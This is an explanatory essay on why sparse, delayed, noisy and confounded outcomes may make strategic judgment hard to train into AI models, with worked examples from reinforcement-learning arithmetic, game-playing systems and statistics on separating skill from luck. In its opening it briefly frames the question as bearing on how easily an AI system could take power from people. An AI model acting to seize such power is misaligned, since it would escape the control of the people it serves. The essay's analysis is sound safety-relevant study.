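# Sparse, delayed and confounded feedback as an obstacle to training AI strategic judgment

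## What is the claim, and what does it rest on?

Developers train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, partly by trial and error. A model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This has worked very well for programming and mathematics. Some writers expect it to work badly for political and business strategy, where results are rare, arrive late and depend on much besides the strategy. If they are right, AI systems could keep improving at engineering while remaining mediocre at strategy, which matters for how easily such a system could take power from people.

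Suppose a model writes a program that calculates income tax. A test suite, which is a set of inputs with known correct outputs, checks the program in seconds. If the program fails, the developer can run the model again with the same instructions and get a different attempt. Now suppose the model writes a plan for a city councillor who wants to win national office in eight years. The plan covers which smaller office to seek first, which allies to make, and when to break with the party leadership. After eight years, the councillor has won or lost once, perhaps because of a recession, and nobody can go back to the first year to try a different ally.

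The plan requires strategic judgment, while the tax program requires very little. Strategic judgment is the ability to choose among courses of action whose value depends on distant events and on other people's responses.

### Training by trial and error

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. A computer picks one fragment at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete, so the same prompt yields different answers on different runs. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, depends on that variety.

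Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the method that most developers of reasoning models now build on. The model answers one prompt several times. A checker gives each answer a reward, the score that training tries to raise, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training procedure then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

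advantage of an answer = its reward − the average reward of the group

If a model writes four answers to a programming problem and only the first passes the tests, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives the first answer an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the first answer more probable and the other three less probable. If three answers had passed, each would have had an advantage of 0.25, and the failure −0.75. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

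The original formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they differ. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that this division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and they recommend leaving it out.

Groups of answers often provide no training signal because the answers are all right or all wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of this happening in a group of *G* answers is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For a problem that the model solves one time in twenty, a group of eight is useless about 66% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to about 215,000 mathematics problems with measured success rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would be wasted. Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning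 cannot improve the model at all on a problem it never solves, because it never receives a reward. The method is therefore wasteful even on the kind of problem that suits it best, but developers accept the waste because attempts require few resources.

Training in which a computer grades the model's attempts got its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from *Tulu 3* (2024). The reward comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite or a comparison with a known answer. This check replaced the reward model, a second AI system trained to predict which answers people would prefer. According to the policy researcher Helen Toner in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the change mattered so much because a developer that relies on human graders gets only as many attempts as it can pay them to grade, and harder tasks need scarcer graders. With an automatic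 check, the main limit is computing power.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an early public demonstration in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each of 10,400 training steps, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million scored answers. Over the run, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The councillor's plan fits this procedure very poorly. A group of sixteen would need sixteen councillors, each pursuing a plan from an identical start. Even if all 512 campaigns in a step ran in parallel, each step would take eight years, so 10,400 steps would take 83,200 years. A useful run might need far fewer steps, but even ten would take eighty years.

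### What makes a task easy to train

The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a general rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025) that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable. The table assesses the tax program and the eight-year plan against each one.

| Wei's condition | The tax program | The eight-year plan |
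|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Met, so far as the tests cover what users need | Half met: everyone agrees who won, but not whether the plan was good |
| Fast to verify: a few seconds per solution | Met | Not met: about 250 million seconds |
| Scalable to verify: many solutions at the same time | Met | Not met: one councillor can follow one plan |
| Low noise: the check tracks the quality of the solution closely | Mostly met | Not met: a sound plan can lose and a poor one can win |
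| Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | Partly met, by the share of tests passed | Partly met, by vote share or the highest office reached |

The last row is less favourable to the plan than it looks. Wei concedes that most AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) fail the fifth condition because each answer is either right or wrong, but replies that the pass-or-fail results can be averaged over many examples. The councillor can't do this with only one example.

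Wei supports the rule by observing that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years met the first four conditions, and that AI systems have solved most of them so far. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. The popular benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to verify, and they offer little evidence about such tasks either way. The rule is a good explanation of why AI progressed first in programming and mathematics, but a weaker guide to progress in other areas.

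Preparation can also make a task easier to verify. A competition problem is trivial to mark once somebody has written an answer key. Wei treats this kind of preparation as a way to make tasks more trainable, although some tasks are hard to prepare this way. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it improves a population's health takes years.

### Who makes the claim

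The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made an early version of this claim in 2022, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They divide work into short-term and long-term by how soon others can judge it. Software, a bridge design or a scientific paper can be judged on its own merits, but a strategy for leading a company or country "cannot be assessed with confidence until it is implemented". Designing a bridge counts as short-term even though the bridge must stand for decades, because engineers can test the design for stability before anyone builds it. Picking stocks for next week's return is also short-term, while planning to maximise a company's value over ten years is long-term. Barak and Edelman add that the training signal may weaken as the number of decisions grows, and that even very able forecasters fail to predict the distant future. They conclude that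 an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI chief executive. Their claim is that a long-term AI planner would have no great advantage over people who use short-term AI, not that one is impossible to build.

They were writing before reinforcement learning worked broadly on language models, and they described it as having "very limited success outside specific realms such as games". That description is out of date, but this weakens their argument less than one might expect. The later successes came first in mathematics and code, where they thought training would be easy, and are little evidence about the areas where they thought it would be hard.

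The line is less clear than Barak and Edelman draw it. A reader of their essay objected that scientists also plan for the long term, and gave the example of Richard Hamilton, who outlined a route to the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, well before Grigori Perelman turned the outline into a proof. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar case in a 2026 conversation with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Grant Sanderson*). Évariste Galois laid the foundations of group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, around 1830, and Patel suggested that checking whether it was a productive idea could take a hundred years. Sanderson noted that the academy of the day had rejected Galois's papers. Patel argued more generally that things without a benchmark are also hard to train for at present, because a benchmark and a training environment are basically the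 same thing. He also warned that people who find a deep reason why AI cannot do something often see it done soon afterwards. Verification can be slow and uncertain in mathematics too, so a job title is a poor guide to whether training will work.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, makes a more modest claim in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026). Dai would like AI systems to be good strategists, because a good enough strategist might recognise that AI self-improvement is too dangerous and help people pause it. But Dai says high-level strategy, like philosophy, suffers from "sparse or absent feedback from reality and dependence on human evaluations". Dai still thinks strategy may be significantly easier to train than philosophy, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and because high-level strategy is continuous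 with lower-level kinds that are easier to train.

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) makes the strongest version of the claim. It argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that for most tasks outside programming the data for practice does not exist. Programmers keep their code and a record of its changes on the website GitHub, but Reed writes that there is "no Github for" negotiating with the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen. The paper concludes that only putting AI to work in the real economy will generate the missing data. This claim is quite specific, though Reed admits to making bombastic claims, often flippantly.

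Reed and Dai would expect different things from a remedy, though they may sound as if they are describing the same shortage. A company that used AI systems for sales calls would collect thousands of outcomes in a month, which would largely answer Reed's complaint for that task. A party that used one for national campaigns would collect very few outcomes in a decade, because deployment produces records of a task only as often as the task comes up.

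### Four obstacles that come apart

Four difficulties recur in these arguments: a long horizon, a delay in calendar time, few and noisy outcomes, and confounding. A task can have any one of them without the others.

The horizon is the number of decisions between the first action and the reward. When many decisions must all go right, success becomes rare. In one simulated problem in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), training that rewarded only the final outcome needed more than 12 million attempts to produce a single success. But a long horizon does not have to mean a long wait. Freeciv, an open-source computer game about building an empire, lasts hundreds of turns, and clear feedback often comes only at the end. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves a game in progress, tries different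 decisions from the saved position and plays each one forward. Returning to a saved position like this is called a reset, and it lets a computer compare decisions from exactly the same starting point as often as the budget allows. Barak and Edelman had already named the reset as one reason for the success of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, and had pointed out that the real world has no equivalent.

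The diet of bison and broccoli is nearly the opposite case. It involves one decision, and the results take years. But researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to follow the diet or not, so they eventually get many results, and the random assignment guards against misleading comparisons.

Outcomes can also be scarce even when they arrive quickly. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was over within two weeks, but the world has seen only a handful of confrontations like it, and luck played some part in each. Scarcity and noise belong together as one obstacle because noisy results do little harm when there are thousands of them, and a single result may be enough when luck plays no part.

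The word "sparse" can be confusing here because in technical writing it often describes tasks where attempts are plentiful and successes are rare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, uses it in this sense to describe verifiable rewards, which are often less noisy than human preferences but may require the model to search a huge space of answers to find a good one. More computing power helps with that search, but it does not increase the number of real events, such as missile crises, that a model can learn strategic judgment from.

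Confounding arises when a hidden circumstance affects both a choice and its outcome, so the two are correlated even if one doesn't cause the other. Suppose a telephone company has millions of records showing which customers it offered a discount and which customers left within the month. If its staff offered discounts mainly to customers who sounded ready to leave, the records will make discounts look harmful. This happens even though the data are plentiful and each case involves only one decision and a short wait.

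The group method avoids this problem in code and mathematics because every answer in a group responds to the same prompt. A hard prompt lowers all the rewards, and subtracting their average removes that effect. Past election campaigns do not come in such groups. If one councillor ran in a good year for the party and another in a bad one, subtracting their average result would leave the effect of the year mixed up with the effect of the plan.

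The eight-year plan has all four obstacles in a strong form, which may be why writers tend to treat them as one. Much strategic work has a milder mix of them. An online shop choosing between two prices makes one decision, can show each price to customers at random, and sees thousands of purchases within a day. This is presumably close to what Dai means by low-level strategy. A supermarket chain deciding where to open its next fifty stores is somewhere in between. It will get only fifty results after a year or two, and some of the most successful stores will also have had the best managers, which makes the effect of location harder to judge.

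## Does a longer wait make a skill harder to train?

A long horizon and a long delay need different remedies. Most of the theory, and nearly all of the successful training, concerns the horizon. Both give good reason to think that a long horizon is manageable when it is easy to run many attempts. There are far fewer ways to offset a long delay.

### Errors that compound

Barak and Edelman argue that the training signal may shrink exponentially as the horizon grows. Suppose every step carries some risk of a dead end, a mistake that no later action can repair. An attempt earns a reward only if it avoids every dead end, so each extra step cuts the share of rewarded attempts by the same percentage. If the risk is 1% per step, 37% of attempts avoid a dead end for 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 does so for 1,000. A developer who compared attempts in groups of sixteen would need about 1,450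 groups, on average, to find one with a success. Barak and Edelman infer that developers will train powerful systems on short tasks, even if those systems later do long ones.

Errors can compound faster than this arithmetic suggests. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) tested a small language model on chains of school mathematics problems, in which each answer supplies a number for the next problem. The model solved 83% of single problems. With independent errors, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains and 57% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35% and 20%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra skills that chains require, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

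Motwani and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When the model trained directly on five-problem chains, its accuracy on them fell from 3.6% to 1.5%. Training on single problems first, and then on chains of two, three, four and five, raised it to 9.8% with the same amount of computing. The model also solved 2% to 4% of chains of six to eight problems, which it had never practised. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that direct training needs a number of attempts per update that grows exponentially with the horizon. With the gradual curriculum, the number grows only in proportion to the horizon, because each stage starts from a model that already gets the earlier steps right most of the time. Rewarding each correct step has the same effect. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports a lookahead of 128 steps from a similar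 curriculum.

A curriculum needs short versions of the task that someone can grade and that exercise the right skill. A chain of sums is easy to shorten to two steps, but the short version of an eight-year campaign for national office might be a single city council vote, and it is unclear how well winning such votes prepares anyone for that office. A developer would hope that practice at reaching nearby goals makes a system better at reaching distant ones, which *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls horizon generalisation.

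### The information in one score

A related argument counts information. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average is:

information per result = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

At a success rate of 1%, this is about 0.08 bits, because failure is almost certain. The table applies the formula to the example with a 1% risk per step.

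| Steps | Attempts that succeed | Information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.45 bits |
| 100 | 37% | 0.95 bits |
| 458 | 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.0007 bits |

Each attempt at the 100-step task is more informative than an attempt at the 10-step task, because the model nearly always completes the shorter one. So a longer horizon is not always worse. As the horizon grows, the information per attempt collapses only when success becomes rare.

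Long attempts also use more computing power. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses the example of o3, an OpenAI model that succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half. If each attempt ran to a million tokens (fragments of text), which is a reasonable guess, training on such tasks would yield less than one bit of information per million tokens. In pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict existing text, every token provides a signal.

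*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) is an essay by a researcher who at first accepted this reasoning and then tried to explain why practice contradicts it. Reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds or thousands of updates, and strong gains can appear after ten. The essay's admittedly speculative explanation is that most of the information in pretraining concerns wording irrelevant to the task, whereas the single bit at the end of an attempt is entirely about success. A few such bits can adjust a model that can already nearly do the task, although they could never teach it a language from scratch.

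This is mildly encouraging for strategy, because a model that has read thousands of histories and memoirs might need only a small adjustment to become a good strategist. But if each of the supermarket chain's fifty stores either succeeds or fails, together they would supply at most fifty bits, and luck reduces that further. Nobody knows whether fifty bits would be close to enough.

### Passing credit backwards

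A final score applies to the whole attempt, so if a model loses a forty-move game, the group method makes all forty moves less likely, even though thirty-nine of them may have been good. Working out which earlier decisions caused the result is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that a longer attempt increases the number of decisions that training adjusts together without revealing which ones mattered. It adds that the resulting noise also depends on the task and the method, and that no universal formula links it to the horizon alone. Barak and Edelman's exponential decline is therefore possible, as they say, but it isn't a general law.

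The classic remedy is a value function, an estimate of the expected final outcome given the present situation. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 50% before its tenth move and 80% after it. On the thirtieth move the estimate falls from 80% to 20%, and the program loses the game. With the value function, the tenth move counts as a gain of 30 percentage points and the thirtieth as a loss of 60, so the program can learn from a good move in a game it lost.

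The program learns these estimates backwards from the end. After enough games, it finds that positions one move from checkmate are nearly always won. It then gives a high value to positions from which it can reach those, and next to the positions before them. The rule for each step is the Bellman equation:

value of a situation = the best available total of (reward now + average value of the next situation)

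Each application of the rule spans a single step, so the program never has to connect an opening move directly with a result forty moves later.

According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, developers have tried value functions for language models, but the simpler group method works better. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found one possible reason in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, where they trained small models to find routes through a network. When they rewarded only the final result, the learned values were biased, but rewarding individual steps removed the bias.

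Xia, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Strategic Optimization*, had more success with poker. They trained one model to predict the long-run value of an action from delayed results, then used its predictions as the reward for a small language model that played poker. In six-player games, this language model won 15.8 big blinds (the standard forced bet) per 100 hands, compared with 3.1 for a version that had only imitated experts. Another model, trained by a standard reinforcement learning method, won more of its hands (25% against 22%) but only 5.6 big blinds per 100, presumably because it won many small pots and lost some large ones. The system had other new features, so the value model may explain only part of the improvement.

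A value function helps when outcomes are plentiful, but it doesn't supply more of them. A poker program can play thousands of hands in an afternoon, and similar situations keep coming up. A value function for politics might have to estimate, for example, a councillor's chance of reaching national office after breaking with the party leadership three years before an election, with perhaps only a handful of comparable careers to learn from.

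### Problems in which the horizon hardly matters

In some problems, the number of attempts needed for training can grow much more slowly than the horizon, although many researchers expected it to grow at least in proportion. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) proved that it need grow only logarithmically in problems that have a fixed list of situations and actions and give a total reward of at most 1 per attempt. When the horizon goes from 100 steps to 1,000, its logarithm rises by only half.

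Their method depends on reusing observations. Once a program has seen what follows from action 3 in situation 7, it can use that observation to simulate any strategy that takes the same action there. A 1,000-step attempt supplies up to 1,000 observations, so a longer attempt involves more decisions but also supplies more data. The program evaluates many strategies in simulation and makes a new real attempt only when it is missing observations.

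This method takes an impractical amount of computing, a problem that Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, solved with a faster one. If *S* is the number of situations, *A* the number of actions and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best strategy, the number of attempts is roughly:

attempts ≈ *SA*/ε² + *S*²*A*/ε

The formula omits constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the horizon. The number of situations matters far more than the number of steps. With 10 situations, 5 actions and a shortfall of 0.1, the formula gives 10,000 attempts, and with 1,000 situations it gives about 50 million.

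Politics meets the condition on rewards, since a councillor can score 1 for winning office and 0 for losing, but it falls far short of the others. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a campaign can define more than a billion situations, most of which will never occur twice. The program must also recognise its situation, but a councillor rarely knows what rivals have agreed in private. The same action must have the same consequences throughout an attempt. If the consequences differ from step to step, Zhang, Ji and Du note that the number of attempts needed unavoidably grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. In politics the rules also change between attempts, because opponents study the last campaign. Finally, the theorems assume that the learner can always begin another attempt, which a councillor cannot always do.

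Other analyses do not rely on the fixed list of situations, so they are more relevant to language models. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares learning from final results with learning from a grade for every step, and proves that final results are sufficient if there are somewhat more of them. Under its bound, a horizon ten times as long needs at most about a thousand times as many attempts for the same accuracy, other things being equal, which is far less than exponential growth. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a smaller gap for chains of reasoning, where learning from final results needs about 6.7 times as many examples as step-by-step grading for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

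But *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the gap can be exponential. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Jia and colleagues start from a set of attempts that already covers the relevant situations and actions, while the exponential gap applies to a learner that gathers its own. That coverage is hard to get in politics. If no councillor in the records broke with the leadership early, the final results of the recorded careers give little indication of what would have happened to one who did.

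### Long games and long programs

Games provided the first practical evidence that a long horizon need not prevent learning. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team battle game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system trained for ten months and learned from about 2 million frames of play every two seconds. If that rate had held throughout, the total would have been about 26 trillion frames. DeepMind, quoted by bit-tech, said that each competing version of AlphaStar, its system for the war game StarCraft II, experienced up to 200 years of play during a 14-day training run. By October 2019, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server (Google DeepMind, 2019). AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games, so it did not have to discover everything by trial and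 error.

Easy resets and repetition explain the success of programs at Dota 2 and StarCraft II better than a short list of legal moves, which Barak and Edelman partly credit for the success of chess programs. A player in either game has a huge range of possible actions at any moment, but a developer can try different attacks against the same defence thousands of times.

Both systems also learned by self-play, in which a program plays against versions of itself. One side wins almost every game, so about half of the attempts earn a reward whether the game lasts fifty moves or twenty thousand. Both players make mistakes, and the one whose mistakes do less damage gets the reward. Elections also produce a winner, however badly all the candidates campaign. The dead-end argument is therefore a fairly weak reason to doubt that AI could learn political strategy, and the lack of repetition is a much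 better one.

By 2026, AI systems were also completing very long tasks outside games, provided that a computer could easily check the results. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two software projects that would each take one person 3 to 30 years. In each, an AI system did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work with very little human help. Redwood Research estimated that the length at which public models could complete half of such tasks in March 2026 was somewhere between a month and several years of human work, if the tasks needed few new ideas. The length at which they would succeed nine times in ten was much shorter.

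The models manage this by writing tests, running them after each change and repairing what fails, so a mistake no longer has to end the attempt. In the earlier example, a model that repaired nine in ten of its otherwise fatal errors would cut the risk of failure from 1% to 0.1% per step and raise the share of attempts that last 1,000 steps from 0.004% to 37%.

Occasional checks can help almost as much as marking every step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a middle course between that and marking only the end, with a check every *k* steps. Suppose a model can test its program every 100 steps and return to the last good version if the test fails. It would need about 2.7 tries on average to get through each stretch, or about 27 short tries to finish 1,000 steps. Without the checks and resets, it would need about 23,000 full attempts.

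METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses a statistical model in which success also declines more slowly than the dead-end argument implies. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula that can be rearranged as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person would need for the task, *h* is the task length at which the AI model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model completes 9% of tasks that are ten times as long as *h*, whereas with a constant risk of fatal error it would complete 0.1%. However, the shape of the curve is an assumption, and there are few data for the longest tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the set of tasks contains relatively few that the latest models cannot do.

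The software results are weaker evidence about judgment. Redwood Research found that models often set poor priorities, and that their judgment was improving substantially more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks. In the two software projects, poor choices did little lasting harm because the models could keep iterating. Deciding which ideas to pursue is much closer to strategy than fixing a failed test is. On a research task that aimed to improve something already well optimised, the system made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mainly because it was bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

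### What calendar delay adds

None of these remedies makes a real outcome arrive sooner. If a developer trains a model to write business plans and scores each plan by the company's profit two years later, the model can go through five successive rounds of learning in a decade. Running ten thousand plans at once would not add a round, and much of the luck in the companies' results would be shared because they operate in the same economy. Starting new plans every month would spread the results more evenly, but each result would still take two years. A simulated company could return a useful score in minutes if it resembled a real one closely enough.

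Five rounds may be enough for some skills. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that must complete a whole batch of attempts before they change strategy. Clinical trials often work this way, because doctors treat one group of patients and then use the results to design the next phase. For a horizon of *H* decisions, with *A* possible actions at each and *K* attempts in total, they proved that near-optimal learning needs a number of batches of at least the order of:

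*H* / log_*A* *K* + log₂ log₂ *K*

With one decision, ten possible actions and a million attempts, the formula gives between four and five batches, ignoring constants. If each batch takes two years, five could be about enough. With a hundred successive decisions, the formula gives about 21 batches, which would take 42 years. Raising the number of attempts from a million to a trillion only reduces this to about 14 batches, or 28 years. Extra attempts help so little because a learner cannot properly explore what follows the fiftieth decision until it knows how to reach that point.

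The bound applies to a learner that starts without knowing how its actions change the situation, so it is probably too pessimistic for a language model that has read a lot about business. Even so, it suggests that delay does the most damage when the horizon is long. A two-year wait for the result of one pricing decision is a nuisance, but learning a hundred-decision strategy could take a whole career if every stage required such a wait.

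By the time a plan's score arrived, the developer would probably also have replaced the model that wrote it. Redwood Research reports that in 2025 the length of task that AI models could complete half the time doubled roughly every three and a half months. At that pace, that length would grow more than a hundredfold in two years.

Old attempts are poor training material for a new language model. Earlier game-playing programs could learn from stored games of almost any age, but *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that even moderately outdated attempts can stall or destabilise the training of language models. A developer can correct for this by weighting each old attempt by how much more likely the new model is to make the same choices, but on long plans the weights become extreme. If the new model is twice as likely to make each of twenty choices, the attempt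 gets a weight of about a million and outweighs nearly everything else.

Better value functions would ease this problem. Wang, Shen and colleagues point out that Q-learning, the value-based method they studied, can learn from attempts that a different model made. Even without better value functions, the new model could still learn something from a two-year-old result by reading about the plan and its outcome, as it would with any other episode in business history.

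## How many outcomes separate skill from luck?

Suppose a developer waits two years for the results of its business plans. Luck will have made some good plans fail and some bad ones succeed, so the developer needs enough results for the luck to average out. The number depends mainly on how large a good plan's advantage is compared with the effect of luck, and on whether the same chance events affected all the plans.

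### The arithmetic

Take a strategy that succeeds 55% of the time, when an ordinary one succeeds 50% of the time. Researchers usually want a test that a strategy with no advantage passes at most 5% of the time, and that a strategy with a real advantage passes at least 80% of the time. The US standards agency derives the number of outcomes for this kind of test in NIST's *Sample sizes required*. With those two thresholds, it is:

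outcomes needed ≈ [(1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *p*₀ is the ordinary success rate and *p*₁ the better one. Telling a 55% success rate from a 50% one takes about 780 outcomes. The United States has held 60 presidential elections, and at one every four years, holding 780 would take more than 3,000 years.

| True success rate, compared with 50% | Outcomes needed |
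|---|---|
| 51% | about 19,600 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 47 |
| 90% | about 10 |

Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of outcomes needed to detect it, so the argument from noise is strongest if good strategy gives only a small advantage. If an AI system won nine in ten evenly matched campaigns, about ten campaigns would be enough to distinguish its skill from luck. The supermarket chain's fifty stores would be just enough to tell a 70% success rate from 50%. But these figures assume that the developer already knows the ordinary success rate. If it had to estimate the rates of two plans, it would need nearly 1,600 outcomes for each to tell 55% from 50%.

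When results are amounts of money, the calculation uses the size of the edge. Suppose an investor beats the market by 3 percentage points in an average year, but luck typically moves the result by 10 points in either direction. The yearly edge is then 0.3 of the yearly noise. The usual test is the t-value, which compares the average edge with the uncertainty about it:

t = (yearly edge / yearly noise) × √(number of years)

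Researchers commonly require a t-value of at least 2, which this investor would reach with average luck after (2/0.3)² years, or about 44. Since the investor's luck could be worse than average, the chance of passing by then is only 50%. An 80% chance takes about 90 years. Among 1,000 investors with no skill, about 23 would pass by luck.

Both calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, but companies in one economy share much of their luck. If *n* is the number of outcomes and *r* the correlation between any two of them, the number of independent outcomes that would carry the same information is:

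effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation *r* of 0.1, the outcomes of a thousand companies provide about as much information as ten independent outcomes. A million companies would provide about the same, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* applies the same correction to students who share a seminar group and reports that most correlations in practice fall between 0 and 0.20, so 0.1 is not extreme. If each two-year round of business plans yielded ten independent outcomes, the developer would need 78 rounds, or 156 years, to collect 780.

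### What luck does to training

A lucky result can reinforce a bad decision. Suppose a councillor breaks with the party leadership, which lowers their chance of reaching national office from 30% to 20%. A scandal then destroys the leadership, and the councillor reaches national office. Training on that career would make the model more likely to recommend breaking with the leadership.

Such errors are common when there are few attempts. Suppose a developer tries two plans once each, one with a 55% chance of success and the other with 50%. Half the time both succeed or both fail, and the group method provides no learning signal. When only one succeeds, it is the worse plan 45% of the time. With ten attempts at each plan, the worse plan wins about 40% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. The figure falls to 23% with a hundred attempts at each and about 1% with a thousand.

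A single wrong update does little harm if thousands more follow, because slightly more of them will be right than wrong. A developer that gets five rounds of learning in a decade can't count on errors averaging out this way. Errors can also persist, because a model that has learned from a lucky plan will write more plans like it and fewer alternatives to compare it with.

A small batch can also teach a model superstitions, which are habits learned from a coincidence. If a model writes sixteen worthless business plans, each with a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, there is a 56% chance that at least one succeeds. If exactly one does, the group method pushes the model fifteen times as hard towards that plan as away from any one of the others. It reinforces everything in that plan, including incidental choices such as launching in March.

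*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) describes the same weakness in training on problems with checkable answers. When successes are rare, each update is based on very few of them, often only one, and is therefore noisy. In mathematics, that one success at least contains a correct answer.

A model can still learn from noisy outcomes if there are enough of them. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a very simple model to predict the answers to 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. They gave each category its own probability of a "yes" and used it to draw each answer at random. The model stated a probability, and its reward was higher the more probability it had given to the answer drawn. Each category had about 500 outcomes, enough to estimate its true rate to within a few percentage points. With three of the four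 training methods they tried, the model learned to state nearly the right probabilities.

The exception was the original group method, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. It drove every prediction to an extreme, and the model gave a 99% probability to any event with a true chance above one half. Its predictions missed the actual frequencies by about 24 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 points when Bereket and Leskovec left out the division. They explain that the rewards for the model's attempts vary more when a likely event fails to happen than when it happens, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the penalty for overconfidence in those cases.

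The same thing happened with a language model trained to predict the results of real gene experiments. Its error was 29 points with the division and 4 points without it. The two versions were almost equally good at guessing which result was more likely, so counting right answers would not have revealed the problem. This could be serious in strategy, because a planner who mistakes a 60% chance for near certainty will not prepare for failure.

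### Chief executives and coaches

Management researchers have argued since at least 1972 about how much of a company's performance depends on its chief executive. In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, Fitza (2014) tested the usual method on data from 1,425 US companies between 1993 and 2012. The method attributes part of the variation in yearly profit relative to assets to the year, the industry and the company, then credits the chief executive with any remaining differences that coincide with who was in charge. On this measure, chief executives accounted for 17.7% of the variation. Fitza then replaced every profit figure with a random number and repeated the analysis 100 times. The method still attributed an average of 13.3% of the variation to chief executives, even though their skill could not have affected the random numbers. Fitza concluded that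 only 3.9% to 5.0% was clearly distinguishable from chance.

The method goes wrong because most chief executives serve for only a few years. The average of five numbers drawn at random usually differs from the average of the full set they came from, and the method attributes that kind of difference to the chief executive.

Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, replied that a better method avoids the error. They rebuilt the data and got similar results with the old method. They then used a multilevel model, which allows for the differences that chance alone would produce between short records. In that model, chief executives accounted for 21.8% of the variation in real profits and 0.1% in random ones. Their reply is convincing about luck that changes independently every year, which is the only kind in Fitza's simulation. But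 they concede that they could not rule out lucky or unlucky events that coincide with one person's tenure. Mary Barra, for example, inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors. They add that such events could hide real skill as easily as imitate it.

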